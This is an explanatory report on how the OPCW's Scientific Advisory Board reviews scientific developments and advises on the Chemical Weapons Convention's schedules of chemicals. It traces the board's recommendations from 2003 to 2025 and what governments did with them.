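# How the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reviews new science, and whether the chemical weapons schedules keep up

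## What are the chemical weapons schedules, and what are they for?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare parts of their chemical industry and open them to inspection. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only states outside it, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*.

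The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. For 26 years it oversaw the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The last of these were destroyed in July 2023, as two OPCW staff members, Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), report in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*. Undeclared weapons are still being found. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Syria's Assad era, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But with the declared stockpiles gone, much of the OPCW's remaining work is to keep anyone from building new ones, which means monitoring a chemical industry whose business is almost entirely peaceful.

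The OPCW relies mainly on three lists in the treaty's Annex on Chemicals, called the schedules, to decide what to monitor. The treaty's ban extends well beyond the chemicals on these lists.

### A ban without a list

Under Article II of the Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The same rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones.

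The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

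Chlorine appears in none of the three schedules, though manufacturers use it in bulk and waterworks disinfect drinking water with it. A waterworks can lawfully store cylinders of chlorine if it keeps only enough for its own treatment plant, because both the purpose and the quantity are permitted. If an armed group seizes those cylinders to release the gas on a town, they become chemical weapons even before anyone opens a valve. Quantity is also tested separately from stated purpose, so if a holder claims the chlorine is for water treatment but stores far more than any treatment plant could use, the stockpile counts as a chemical weapon whatever the paperwork says.

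The definition also covers munitions and devices designed to do harm through the toxicity of such chemicals, so a shell built for this purpose is a chemical weapon even when it is empty. The ban extends beyond governments because each member must make it a crime under national law to do what the Convention forbids states to do, as the OPCW explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

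Because the ban is this broad, it covers a new poison from the day somebody makes it for use as a weapon, without a committee having to meet first. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, wrote in its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2003) that without this breadth, the treaty would not cover agents that nobody had yet disclosed or even discovered.

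### What the lists are for

Inspectors cannot see intent or visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so routine checks rely on named chemicals, measured quantities and known plants. The schedules name the chemicals. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Some entries name a single chemical and others a whole family, so a short list can cover many chemicals. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023.

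Under the annex, members take four criteria into account when deciding which chemicals to list: whether anyone has made or used the chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, its role as a precursor, and how much peaceful use it has. For Schedule 1, they also consider whether its structure is close to that of a chemical already listed there. The annex sets no score or cut-off, and its wording gets weaker with each schedule: a Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, a Schedule 2 chemical has properties that "could", and a Schedule 3 chemical has properties that "might".

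Schedule 1 lists chemicals, including nerve and blister agents, that have a record or high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use. The treaty allows some use of them because they are needed to test gas masks and develop antidotes. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits their production and possession to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes and caps a state's total stock at one tonne at any time. Most production must take place at a single small facility that the government approves and the OPCW inspects systematically and monitors with on-site instruments. Before a state sends any of these chemicals to another member, both must normally give the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

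Schedule 2 covers chemicals, many of them precursors, that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, on the Federation of American Scientists site, sets three declaration thresholds according to how dangerous the chemical is. Each inspection threshold is ten times higher than the matching declaration threshold. Inspectors check that a plant is making no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody is diverting the product.

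Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in very large volumes, including some that armies once used as weapons. Its thresholds are therefore higher than those for Schedules 1 and 2, and the OPCW does not inspect every plant above them. Under *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, software picks sites at random, weighted for geographical balance and for what the OPCW knows about each site.

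A further regime covers plants that make organic chemicals on none of the schedules. A plant whose equipment switches readily from one product to another could switch to making a weapon, and the UK government (2016) gives this versatility as the reason such plants are inspected. The rules in *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, set a lower declaration threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

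| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unlisted organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Production facilities and all transfers | Plant sites above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Plant sites above 30 tonnes a year | Plant sites above 200 tonnes a year in total, or with a plant above 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
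| Routine inspection | Systematic, at declared facilities | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes, random selection | Above 200 tonnes, random selection |
| Length of a visit | According to risk | Up to 96 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Trade with non-members | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only with an end-use certificate from the receiving state | No special limit |

The random visits are also few. Each year a state can receive at most three, plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it declares under the rules for Schedule 3 and for unlisted organic chemicals, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 340 or more could receive at most 20.

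When inspectors visit a plant that makes unlisted chemicals, their particular aim under Part IX is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. If they take samples, they test them for undeclared scheduled chemicals. So even the only part of the routine inspection system that covers plants making unlisted chemicals relies on the schedules to determine what inspectors look for there.

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 states reported declarable activities for 2024 and another 11 filed declarations to report that they had none. Twenty-four states announced work at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, and 37 expected activity at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant sites that year.

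The treaty has one tool that does not depend on the schedules. In a challenge inspection, according to the definition FAS reproduces, one member asks the OPCW to inspect any facility or location on another member's territory. Unlike the routine system, this requires a government to have a suspicion and be willing to act on it publicly.

A few of the convention's legal definitions depend on the schedules. A riot control agent, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare, is by definition a chemical that appears in no schedule, so listing a chemical takes it out of that category. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility refers to Schedule 1 chemicals, but also to any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no peaceful use above one tonne a year.

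### Who decides

All the member states meet every year in the Conference of the States Parties, which takes the OPCW's main decisions. About every five years they also hold a review conference to examine how the treaty is working, and they must take scientific developments into account. An Executive Council of 41 members oversees the work between the yearly meetings and advises the Conference. The Director-General, currently Sabrina Dallafior, heads the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff who receive declarations, choose which sites to inspect and send the inspectors.

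The Scientific Advisory Board's 25 members advise the Director-General, who forwards their reports to the member states with a separate assessment. In 2003, for instance, the Director-General put some of the board's findings to the review conference as recommendations and suggested that the Council go through the more detailed ones. Only the member states can add a chemical to a schedule, through a special procedure in the treaty.

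### What inspectors can recognise

The schedules name chemicals, but inspectors also need reference measurements to identify a substance in a sample. The OPCW keeps these in its Central Analytical Database, and inspectors and laboratories compare them with their own measurements. The inspectors' main instrument separates a sample into its components, breaks up the molecules of each component and weighs the fragments. This produces a pattern characteristic of that component, and software searches the database for a match.

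When the board described the system in 2003, the library that inspectors loaded on site held data on about 600 scheduled chemicals, including precursors and breakdown products. It was deliberately narrow, to protect information that companies guard closely. A general commercial library would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also show inspectors much of what was in the sample. With the OPCW's own library, inspectors learn whether a listed chemical is present and little else, which makes the inspections acceptable to industry.

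But an instrument with such a library cannot identify chemicals the library lacks. In a note accompanying the board's report, the then Director-General conceded that if the tools of verification stop at the schedules, verification is "blinded" to unlisted chemicals that could serve as weapons. The Director-General added that this might not matter much in most routine inspections. That seems fair for a visit to an ordinary plant with an honest declaration, but it is less reassuring for the rare visit where something is wrong, which is the case inspections exist for. A library is easier to extend than a treaty annex, and the board wanted it to include data on some unlisted chemicals, confidentially if necessary.

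### What an old list costs

A government that produced a new nerve agent for war would break the Convention even if the schedules had not been updated to include it. But the limits on making and trading Schedule 1 chemicals would not apply to the agent, and no plant would have to declare it by name. Inspectors on a routine visit would be looking for other things, and the library they use to identify chemicals might have no pattern for it.

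The board observed in 2003 that any revision of the schedules would leave out some chemicals that could do harm, and that some risk is unavoidable if verification is to stay acceptable, feasible and affordable. It did not think that every toxic chemical should come under routine checks. The OPCW does not routinely count a waterworks' chlorine cylinders, for example. One could conclude that the age of the lists matters rather little, since the ban also applies to unlisted chemicals and the lists were always going to be partial. Or one could hold that a ban is worth much less without routine checks, and that each new agent outside the schedules leaves a little more of the ban without them.

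## How does the Scientific Advisory Board turn new science into advice?

The Convention's text provides for scientific advice. No other disarmament treaty does this, according to *Statement by Mr Günter Povoden, Chairperson of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* (Povoden, 2024). The legal basis is three paragraphs of Article VIII, which sets up the OPCW. Under paragraph 21(h), which Lewik reprints, the Conference of the States Parties must review scientific developments that could affect the treaty and direct the Director-General to establish a board of independent experts. Paragraph 45, as summarised by The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, makes the Director-General responsible for organising the board, appointing its members and setting up temporary working groups, in consultation with member states. Paragraph 22 requires the review conferences to consider such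 developments, and the board writes a report for each conference to help it do so.

The negotiators had not settled the board's terms of reference when the treaty entered into force, and the Conference adopted them only in December 1997, according to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). Under these terms, the board advises the Director-General so that the Director-General can advise governments. The board's rules of procedure allow members, when acting as such, to communicate formally with governments only through the Technical Secretariat.

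### Who sits on the board

The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) set the rules for choosing the board's 25 members. Any member state may nominate experts, who must be citizens of a member state. The Director-General chooses among them after consulting governments, and must cover the relevant fields of science and distribute seats fairly among the regions. Members serve at most two consecutive three-year terms and sit as individuals, not as representatives of the states that nominated them.

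These rules have hardly changed. In 2004 the Conference raised the number of seats from 20 to 25 to make it easier for the Director-General to balance fields and regions, according to the OPCW's *Addition of Five Seats to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). The Secretariat's January 2024 call for nominations gave the same limit of two three-year terms (OPCW, 2024). The Conference has relaxed that limit once, when it let five of the ten members due to leave in 2010 stay one more year and the other five stay two more, according to the OPCW's *Terms of Office of Members of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2009).

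Nearly all the members have full-time jobs elsewhere, many of them in defence. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) lists 23 members who took part in the April 2025 session. Nine came from defence laboratories or other military institutions, including one who had retired, and one worked for the Malaysian authority that carries out the Convention. Most of the others were from universities and civilian research institutes. None of the 23 came from a chemical manufacturer, although the terms of reference name chemical companies as one source of members.

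Such a board would be hard to staff without defence scientists, because they are the people who work with nerve agents. Norman Govan, for example, worked at Britain's defence laboratory and was senior scientific adviser for the clean-up of Salisbury after the 2018 nerve agent attack, according to a UK government press release. He sat on the board with Victor Kholstov, a member from Russia, which Britain holds responsible for the attack. Both men left the board at the end of 2025.

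The rules address conflicts of interest member by member. Members must tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect, or appear to affect, their impartiality. The Director-General informs the rest of the board and may ask the member to give up either the activity or their work on the board. Members also sign secrecy agreements, and the Director-General can dismiss them for serious breaches. Even with these rules, many members return to government jobs after each session.

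### How a subject reaches the board

The board's chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who can add any item within the board's terms of reference. Outside speakers introduce many of the subjects. In April 2025 an Algerian chemist, Moussa Mokhtari, briefed the board on pesticides. Two months later, the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, asked the board to cover pesticides in its next report to a review conference and to pay particular attention to agricultural drones and sprayers (OPCW, *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board*, 2025).

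The terms of reference require one meeting a year. The board met three times in 2021 and three times in 2022, when the pandemic kept it from meeting in person for much of the time. It returned to one session a year in 2023. The April 2025 session lasted four days. Ten outside speakers briefed the board, Secretariat staff reported on Syria and Ukraine, and the chairs of two working groups described their progress. Volunteers formed a drafting committee, and the board adopted its report on the last afternoon.

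The board adopts its reports by consensus. If members cannot agree on a conclusion or recommendation, the report is supposed to record the minority view. Povoden told governments in 2024 that the board had produced all its reports by consensus. Consensus gives the reports weight because scientists from rival states have agreed to every line. However, members may also drop or soften warnings that another member would object to. The sessions are closed, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

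The Director-General then replies in a note to the Executive Council. In 2025 the Board's session ended on 4 April, the reply was dated 10 June, and the Council met in July.

The Director-General can send the board questions between sessions if they are too urgent or too narrow for this cycle. Past requests have concerned medical treatment for victims, how long samples keep, how to treat certain variants of scheduled chemicals, and which riot control agents states must declare. The OPCW's 2023 report mentions only one request completed since the previous review. It concerned new types of nerve agents. The Director-General asked governments for information about these agents on 2 May 2018, and the board's response is dated 3 July, two months later.

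### Temporary working groups

When a subject needs more than a few briefings, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group of board members and outside experts to study it for a fixed period. There have been seven such groups since 2011.

| Subject | Period of work | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of chemistry and biology | November 2011 to November 2013 | June 2014 |
| Education and outreach | November 2012 to September 2014 | November 2014 |
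| Verification | March 2013 to May 2015 | June 2015 |
| Investigative science and technology | February 2018 to December 2019 | December 2019 |
| Analysis of biotoxins (poisons made by living things) | 2021 to 2023 | April 2023 |
| Chemical forensics | From January 2024, for two years | Due in early 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence | From January 2025, for one year | March 2026 |

The board had no active working group between mid-2015 and early 2018. Instead, it held four workshops in 2016 and 2017, according to the list of documents on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page. They covered chemical forensics, the toxicity of chemical warfare agents and how to treat casualties, emerging technologies, and trends in chemical production.

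The Director-General gives each group a written mandate that sets a specific issue and a deadline. The board's chair picks a board member to lead the group, subject to the Director-General's approval. The Director-General appoints the other experts, either from lists that governments provide or at the suggestion of board members.

The AI group's mandate shows how detailed the questions can be. It covered six technical areas, including the planning of chemical syntheses, automated production and the prediction of chemical properties. For each area, the group had to say what had newly become possible, what obstacles remained, and which non-technical factors might speed up or slow adoption. Six more questions concerned the treaty, such as what signs might reveal misuse and how AI could affect verification. The group split into four subgroups, held three full meetings between April and September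 2025, and planned online meetings every two weeks to keep up with the field.

A group's finished report goes to the board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General. The board reviews it and may add comments, but the rules require it to attach the group's report to its own annual report "without modification". Outside specialists' findings can therefore reach governments even if the board has reservations about them.

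Most of the board's money comes from outside the OPCW's budget. When the Conference adopted the terms of reference, it decided that the regular budget would pay for travel and daily expenses at the annual meeting, and that the board must hold any other meeting at no cost to the OPCW. Everything else depends on voluntary contributions, some of which go into a trust fund. The board said in 2025 that funding from the European Union and the United States had made its two current working groups possible, and it thanked Mexico and the Philippines for recent contributions to the fund. The European Union also paid for two workshops in 2022. A subject that interests no donor is less likely to get a working group, although donors do not write the questions.

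The speed of the process varies a great deal. In 2016, the board held its workshop on chemical forensics, which tries to work out where and how someone made a chemical. The investigative science group then called for stronger forensic skills, particularly in chemical profiling, and the board wrote in its 2023 report that profiling deserved its own review. The forensics group started in January 2024 and aimed to finish its report by the end of 2025, nearly ten years after the workshop. Work on AI moved faster once the board had asked for a group at the end of May 2024. The group began seven months later, and the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in March 2026. But the board had already discussed AI in its 2018 report to the review conference.

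### The report to the review conference

The board pulls this work together in its report to each review conference. It has written five, dated 2003, 2008, 2012, 2018 and 2023. For the latest, it drew on 21 meetings and workshops (apparently nine regular sessions, ten working group meetings and two workshops) with 546 participants from 50 member states. These included 227 presentations and briefings and produced 19 reports. Members also used scientific papers, patents, outside conferences and their own expertise.

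The board removed all references to scientific literature and open sources from the public version, "for clarity", and said that governments could ask for a fully referenced version. There may be good reasons to keep some references out of a public document about toxic chemicals, but readers without the full version cannot easily check a finding against the papers and patents behind it.

Director-General Arias replied on the same day, 22 February 2023, in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). He went through the recommendations by subject, mostly agreeing with the board and in places setting priorities or asking for more work. For example, he called the changing technology of chemical production a priority for the Secretariat and asked the board to follow AI "with renewed interest". At its session the following year, the board recommended an AI working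 group.

This step gives the Director-General, who heads the organisation, a good deal of influence. Governments receive the full report and a shorter document in which the Director-General says which parts matter most.

### What governments do with the advice

Governments can discuss the advice in several places. The Executive Council's agenda has a separate item for the board, as in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and Povoden briefed the yearly Conference as the board's chair in 2024. States may comment at these meetings but don't have to. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies. Welcoming a recommendation doesn't commit a government to anything, and no rule obliges states to accept the board's advice or to explain why they reject it.

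The outcome of a recommendation is also hard to trace. In September 2014 the Director-General published a status report on the science recommendations made to the 2013 review conference. The OPCW's incomplete list of board documents includes no later report of this kind.

The board's formal role in changing the schedules begins only after a member state proposes a change to the Annex on Chemicals. Its terms of reference then let it advise on the proposal. The board cannot propose a change itself, but it can point out problems with the schedules in its ordinary reports, and it has done so.

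The board also depends on what others are willing to tell it. In 2023 it listed its sources as scientific literature, patents, meetings, briefings, earlier reports and its members' own knowledge, but not intelligence. This matters most for weapons that a state has developed in secret, because there may be little published science to review. The board complained in 2023 that it still lacked basic information on the nerve agents added to Schedule 1 in 2019, and it asked governments to share what they had. A member from a defence laboratory might know more than has been published but may not be free to share it.

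The board's members meet for only a few days a year, so they rely on a small team in the Secretariat to do most of the background research. Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, leads the team, which includes Clapham. In 2025 the board urged the Secretariat to recruit more people with expertise in emerging technologies.

### Preparing for the next review

In May 2024, the board first discussed its report for the next review conference, which is due around 2028. By April 2025, it had a detailed map of possible topics, based on that discussion and its previous report. Members argued over whether some fields had changed enough since 2023 to be worth covering again. They also proposed seven workshops.

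Two of the seven workshops concern the schedules. One would collect technical information on the chemicals added in 2019. The other would give governments a scientific basis for their discussions about adapting the annex and matters such as declaration thresholds. Arias supported the whole list but picked out three topics as particularly useful: cheap detectors, medical preparedness, and chemicals that act on the central nervous system. He did not single out either workshop on the schedules. When workshops depend on donations, the Director-General's preferences may well affect which ones take place.

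The board's fortieth session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's 2025 summary of the AI group's third meeting. Matteo Guidotti, an Italian chemist, had been elected to chair the board that year. The May meeting was to be the first regular session since the AI group had finished, and the forensics group had timed its report for the board to consider there. No public account of the session's decisions had appeared by early December 2026.

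Hotchkiss recommended in 2025 that the board finish its report by early autumn 2027, which leaves it about nine months. Governments had almost seven months to read the board's report before the 2018 review conference, but less than three months before the 2023 conference. If the board keeps to the recommended date and the next conference meets in spring 2028, governments will again have more than half a year.

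## What has the board said about the schedules, and what did governments do?

The board has discussed the schedules in all five of its reports to review conferences. It suggested only once, in 2018, that governments consider reviewing them as a whole, and no such review appears to have followed. Governments added four entries for new nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, but they did so in response to an attack.

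| Report | What the board found | What it recommended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Amending the schedules was not practical "at this stage" | Keep the lists under review; governments should send in data on new agents | The Director-General agreed, and the conference affirmed that the ban is comprehensive |
| 2008 | Adding many chemicals would make declarations and inspections more burdensome | Rely on the breadth of the ban; adapt inspections of plants that make unlisted chemicals | The Director-General agreed, and the lists stayed as they were |
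| 2012 | The Convention's definition covers every candidate chemical | Nothing specific on reviewing or amending the lists | The lists stayed as they were |
| 2018 | Chemistry and the chemical industry had changed substantially | Consider a review of the schedules | The conference agreed no final report; the 2019 additions came by another route |
| 2023 | Little information was available on the 2019 additions | Share data and hold workshops | The Director-General repeated the appeal; the conference agreed no final report |

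### From "not practical" to a suggested review

In the report the OPCW published in April 2003, the board did not want to amend the schedules yet, but it gave three reasons for keeping them under review. A state could break the Convention with unlisted chemicals. Certain new unlisted compounds posed a distinct risk, and their number was growing. Unlisted chemicals might also appeal to anyone who wanted to avoid detection.

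The board's analysis was more pessimistic than its conclusion. Every chemical in Schedule 1 had been public knowledge for more than 20 years, so the list contained nothing a weapons programme might have developed more recently. Governments tended to list a chemical only if they knew somebody had made it into a weapon, or if it was highly toxic and had no legitimate use. The board wrote that with this approach, the OPCW and its members "could be caught entirely by surprise".

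The board said little about why amendment was impractical, but the then Director-General gave some reasons in the note that accompanied the report. Unlisted chemicals that could serve as weapons had already existed when governments negotiated the treaty, so the situation had not fundamentally changed. Amendment could also help weapons spread, because information about new agents is sensitive and a treaty annex is public. The board asked governments to send the OPCW what they knew, in confidence if necessary. It would not speculate about secret chemical agents, but it pointed to one unlisted family of nerve agents that met some of the criteria for Schedule 1.

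By 2008 the board's main argument was that adding "a large number" of toxic compounds to the schedules would burden the companies and officials who file declarations and the inspectors who check them. It expected the number of such compounds open to abuse to rise steadily. In the covering note, which the OPCW published with the report, the then Director-General told governments that the board had "advised against adding new chemicals to the schedules". This overstated the board's position, because its objection to adding a large number of chemicals did not rule out adding two or three. A diplomat who read only the note could easily have concluded that the scientists opposed any additions.

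In 2008, the board did think the OPCW had to change how many inspections it carried out at plants making unlisted organic chemicals, how it chose the sites, and how it set inspectors' objectives for unlisted chemicals.

Outsiders were soon calling for the schedules to be revised. In remarks that the OPCW circulated before the 2013 conference, Stefan Mogl of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who then chaired the board, said it had made no specific recommendation to review or amend them, "as has been proposed by some observers". He stressed that the Convention's definition would cover any chemical that somebody might use as a weapon. The ban is that broad, but inspections depend on the schedules. In the OPCW's 2012 report, the board had written that inspection teams could not test for unscheduled toxic chemicals unless they sent samples to an outside laboratory, and had called this a weakness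 in detecting the return of chemical weapons. It also wrote that it had too little peer-reviewed information to assess an alleged new class of nerve agents.

In April 2018 the board changed its advice. It wrote in the OPCW's 2018 report that a review of the schedules "should be considered", given how chemistry and industry had changed in the quarter-century since governments settled them. The review would cover whether each chemical was in the right schedule and whether governments should add or remove any. The board also wanted to know whether the OPCW could accurately monitor Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in very large quantities, for example more than 100,000 tonnes a year.

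The board named several groups of chemicals to look at, including toxic industrial chemicals, toxins, salts of listed chemicals and bioregulators, which are substances the body uses to control its processes. It wanted to revisit declaration thresholds too, because a growing number of plants make small amounts of very potent medicines. It also thought the OPCW might exempt some plants that have to file declarations but matter little to the treaty.

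Much of the supporting argument was old. The board repeated its 2003 warning about surprise almost word for word, changing "more than 20 years" to "more than 35 years". The case for a review already existed, and the board had mainly become more willing to recommend one. One reason may be that the declared stockpiles were nearly gone. The board wrote that updating the lists might help keep chemical weapons from coming back once destruction was complete.

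In the OPCW's 2023 report, the board said that the additions governments made in 2019 had "significantly expanded" the list of Schedule 1 chemicals. It concentrated on the missing information about the new entries, asking for workshops where experts could exchange it, and did not repeat its call for a general review. It asked for the workshops again in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). According to the OPCW, the board referred in 2025 to "ongoing discussions" about adapting the annex, so some governments are evidently talking about further changes.

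The board has had more success with its 2003 request to include some unlisted chemicals in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. In 2008 it asked for data on riot control agents and on the contents of old and abandoned weapons, and the Director-General endorsed the request. In 2013 Mogl still warned that a database strictly limited to listed chemicals might keep inspectors from detecting others. In 2023 the board reported that the OPCW had added validated data on both listed and unlisted chemicals since the 2018 conference and had issued a new version of the database every year.

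### Which forms of a listed chemical count?

Members do not always agree on which forms of a listed chemical its entry covers, and the board has spent a good deal of its time on this narrower problem.

The longest dispute concerns salts. Some listed chemicals can exist as a base or as a salt, which is often easier to handle. The negotiators wrote "and corresponding salts" into some entries but not others. In 1998 a majority of the board's members recommended treating every salt like its parent chemical, because the two normally make no essential difference to the user. Government experts meeting in 2000 did not support this. The 2003 review conference encouraged the Executive Council to put the matter on its list of outstanding issues, but government experts again did not support the recommendation when they met in 2004. The board reaffirmed its advice in 2012 and 2018, and governments still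 had not adopted it.

The board recorded that states had disagreed "on regulatory grounds". A Secretariat paper from January 2011 suggests that these grounds concerned declarations. Covering all salts would affect declarations most for Schedule 3, because industry uses salts of some of those chemicals widely and for many purposes. Governments therefore had to consider how many companies would need to file new paperwork, as well as the scientists' question of whether a salt is as hazardous as its parent chemical. A rule limited to Schedule 1 would have avoided much of this paperwork, but the board kept recommending one that covered all the schedules.

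A second argument is about the registry numbers printed beside the names of chemicals in the schedules. The Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known chemicals, assigns these numbers, and some governments seem to have wondered whether they are part of the legal definition. The board advised against that reading in four reports, from 2003 to 2018, because a single chemical can have several numbers. Saxitoxin, one of the two toxins in Schedule 1, has seven for its various forms, and the number in the treaty is not for the form that a weapons programme once produced. In 2008 the Director-General agreed that the numbers have no regulatory power. By then the Secretariat had worked with the European chemical industry's association to identify the numbers that correspond to each entry, for use in an OPCW handbook.

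The Director-General later asked the board about two other kinds of variant. Chemists sometimes replace an atom in a molecule with a heavier or lighter version of the same element, called an isotope, to track the molecule in an experiment. Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. In April 2016 the board advised that all such variants belong in the same schedule as the parent chemical. It reasoned that an ordinary sample already contains a natural mixture of isotopes, so a sample with more of one isotope should not be treated differently. Stereoisomers can differ in potency, but people could use any of them to affect life processes. The board repeated this advice in 2018. Governments do not appear to have made a decision on it, and the board's 2023 recommendations do not return to the subject.

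Toxins are awkward to list because living things make them in many versions. Ricin, the other toxin in Schedule 1, occurs naturally in castor beans, and in 2000 the Conference of the States Parties decided that castor oil processing plants do not have to report under Schedule 1. The board's 2008 definition of ricin covered both natural and man-made variants, and it turned out to include some much less toxic molecules that researchers were studying as cancer treatments. The board soon narrowed the wording to exclude them.

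The board also considered whether saxitoxin belonged in Schedule 1. In 2008, some members pointed out that moving it to Schedule 2 would greatly reduce paperwork, and that very small quantities have quite a few legitimate uses. By 2012 the board had concluded that both toxins in Schedule 1 should stay there.

In 1999 and 2000, governments relaxed the 30-day notice rule for Schedule 1 transfers. For transfers of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes, notice at the time of the transfer is now enough. In 2010 the board proposed extending this exemption to ricin and to samples for chemical analysis, and allowing recipients to pass these small amounts on to other members. Laboratories had struggled to send each other samples for an international exercise on ricin analysis. The board repeated the proposal in its 2012 report, apparently without result.

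The board had to revise its view of Schedule 1 chemicals that form at one stage of an industrial process and are used up at the next. In 2008 it knew of only one way this might happen and called the issue "purely academic", and the Director-General advised dropping it. Two years later a member state found an undeclared process of this kind at a pharmaceutical company. The board then searched the patent literature and found 87 processes, patented since 1940, that used certain Schedule 1 chemicals as intermediates. A patent does not show that anybody uses the process, so the board recommended that governments check their industries. Since 2015 the OPCW has also had a procedure for inspectors who come across Schedule 1 chemicals as unavoidable by-products.

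The advice that got results was mostly advice the Secretariat could carry out itself, such as adding to a database or a handbook. Governments must decide the questions about salts, isotopic variants and transfers, and there is little sign that they have decided any of them since the change of 1999 and 2000.

### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

CNS-acting chemicals include medicines such as the opioids used in anaesthesia. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define "law enforcement", and for years members disagreed over whether police could lawfully spray CNS-acting chemicals to knock people out. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping such a chemical into the building, and more than 120 hostages died.

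The board published its first review conference report six months later. It knew of work on new "non-lethal" chemical weapons, including what it called incapacitants and calmatives, and thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound with a sufficient margin of safety. It was less categorical in 2008, when it said that drug companies were discovering many compounds that act very selectively on the central nervous system, and that it remained to be seen whether any would challenge the Convention. The board saw advantages in having states declare all the chemicals they stockpile for law enforcement, including types, quantities and delivery systems. The Director-General added that work on delivering such chemicals for police use might be hard to distinguish from a weapons programme, and suggested that the 2008 conference could begin an evaluation.

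By 2012 the board had explained more fully why a drug that is safe in a hospital is dangerous as an aerosol. A doctor gives a measured dose to one patient, but an aerosol spreads unevenly, so some people inhale far more than others. The people exposed also differ in age and health and react differently to the same dose. Police would probably want the chemical to work quickly, which further narrows the margin between a dose that sedates and one that kills. The toxicity data that drug companies publish usually come from small rodents, whose reactions may be a poor guide to those of larger species. For these reasons the board rejected the term "non-lethal" for such chemicals, writing that the toxicity of any chemical is a matter of dosage.

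The board also had to distinguish chemicals that act on the central nervous system (CNS) from riot control agents, which irritate the eyes, skin and airways for a short time. In 2014, at the Director-General's request, it reviewed 59 chemicals that states had declared or researched as riot control agents, or could buy for that use, and found that 17 met the treaty's definition. A second review in 2017 left the list unchanged. In 2018 the board wrote that CNS-acting chemicals do not meet the definition and that their use in law enforcement had caused deaths and permanent harm. It considered the technical discussion "exhausted", saw no value in reopening it, and described the issue as "now in the policy domain", which left it to governments to act.

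Governments acted three years later, when the Conference decided on 1 December 2021 that releasing CNS-acting chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The decision is an interpretation of the Convention and does not change its text. It applies the general purpose criterion by ruling out law enforcement as a justification for using these chemicals as aerosols. The members also noted that munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people by releasing these chemicals count as chemical weapons.

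The board's advice shaped the text. In the preamble, the Conference quoted the board's 2018 finding on safety margins and recalled the deaths. The members also wrote that their understanding rested on "the current state of scientific and technological progress", so they asked the Director-General to have the board keep reviewing the field and report on it to every review conference at least. The board had wanted to close the subject, but continued review is sensible because the decision rests on the absence of a safe chemical, and somebody needs to check whether one has appeared.

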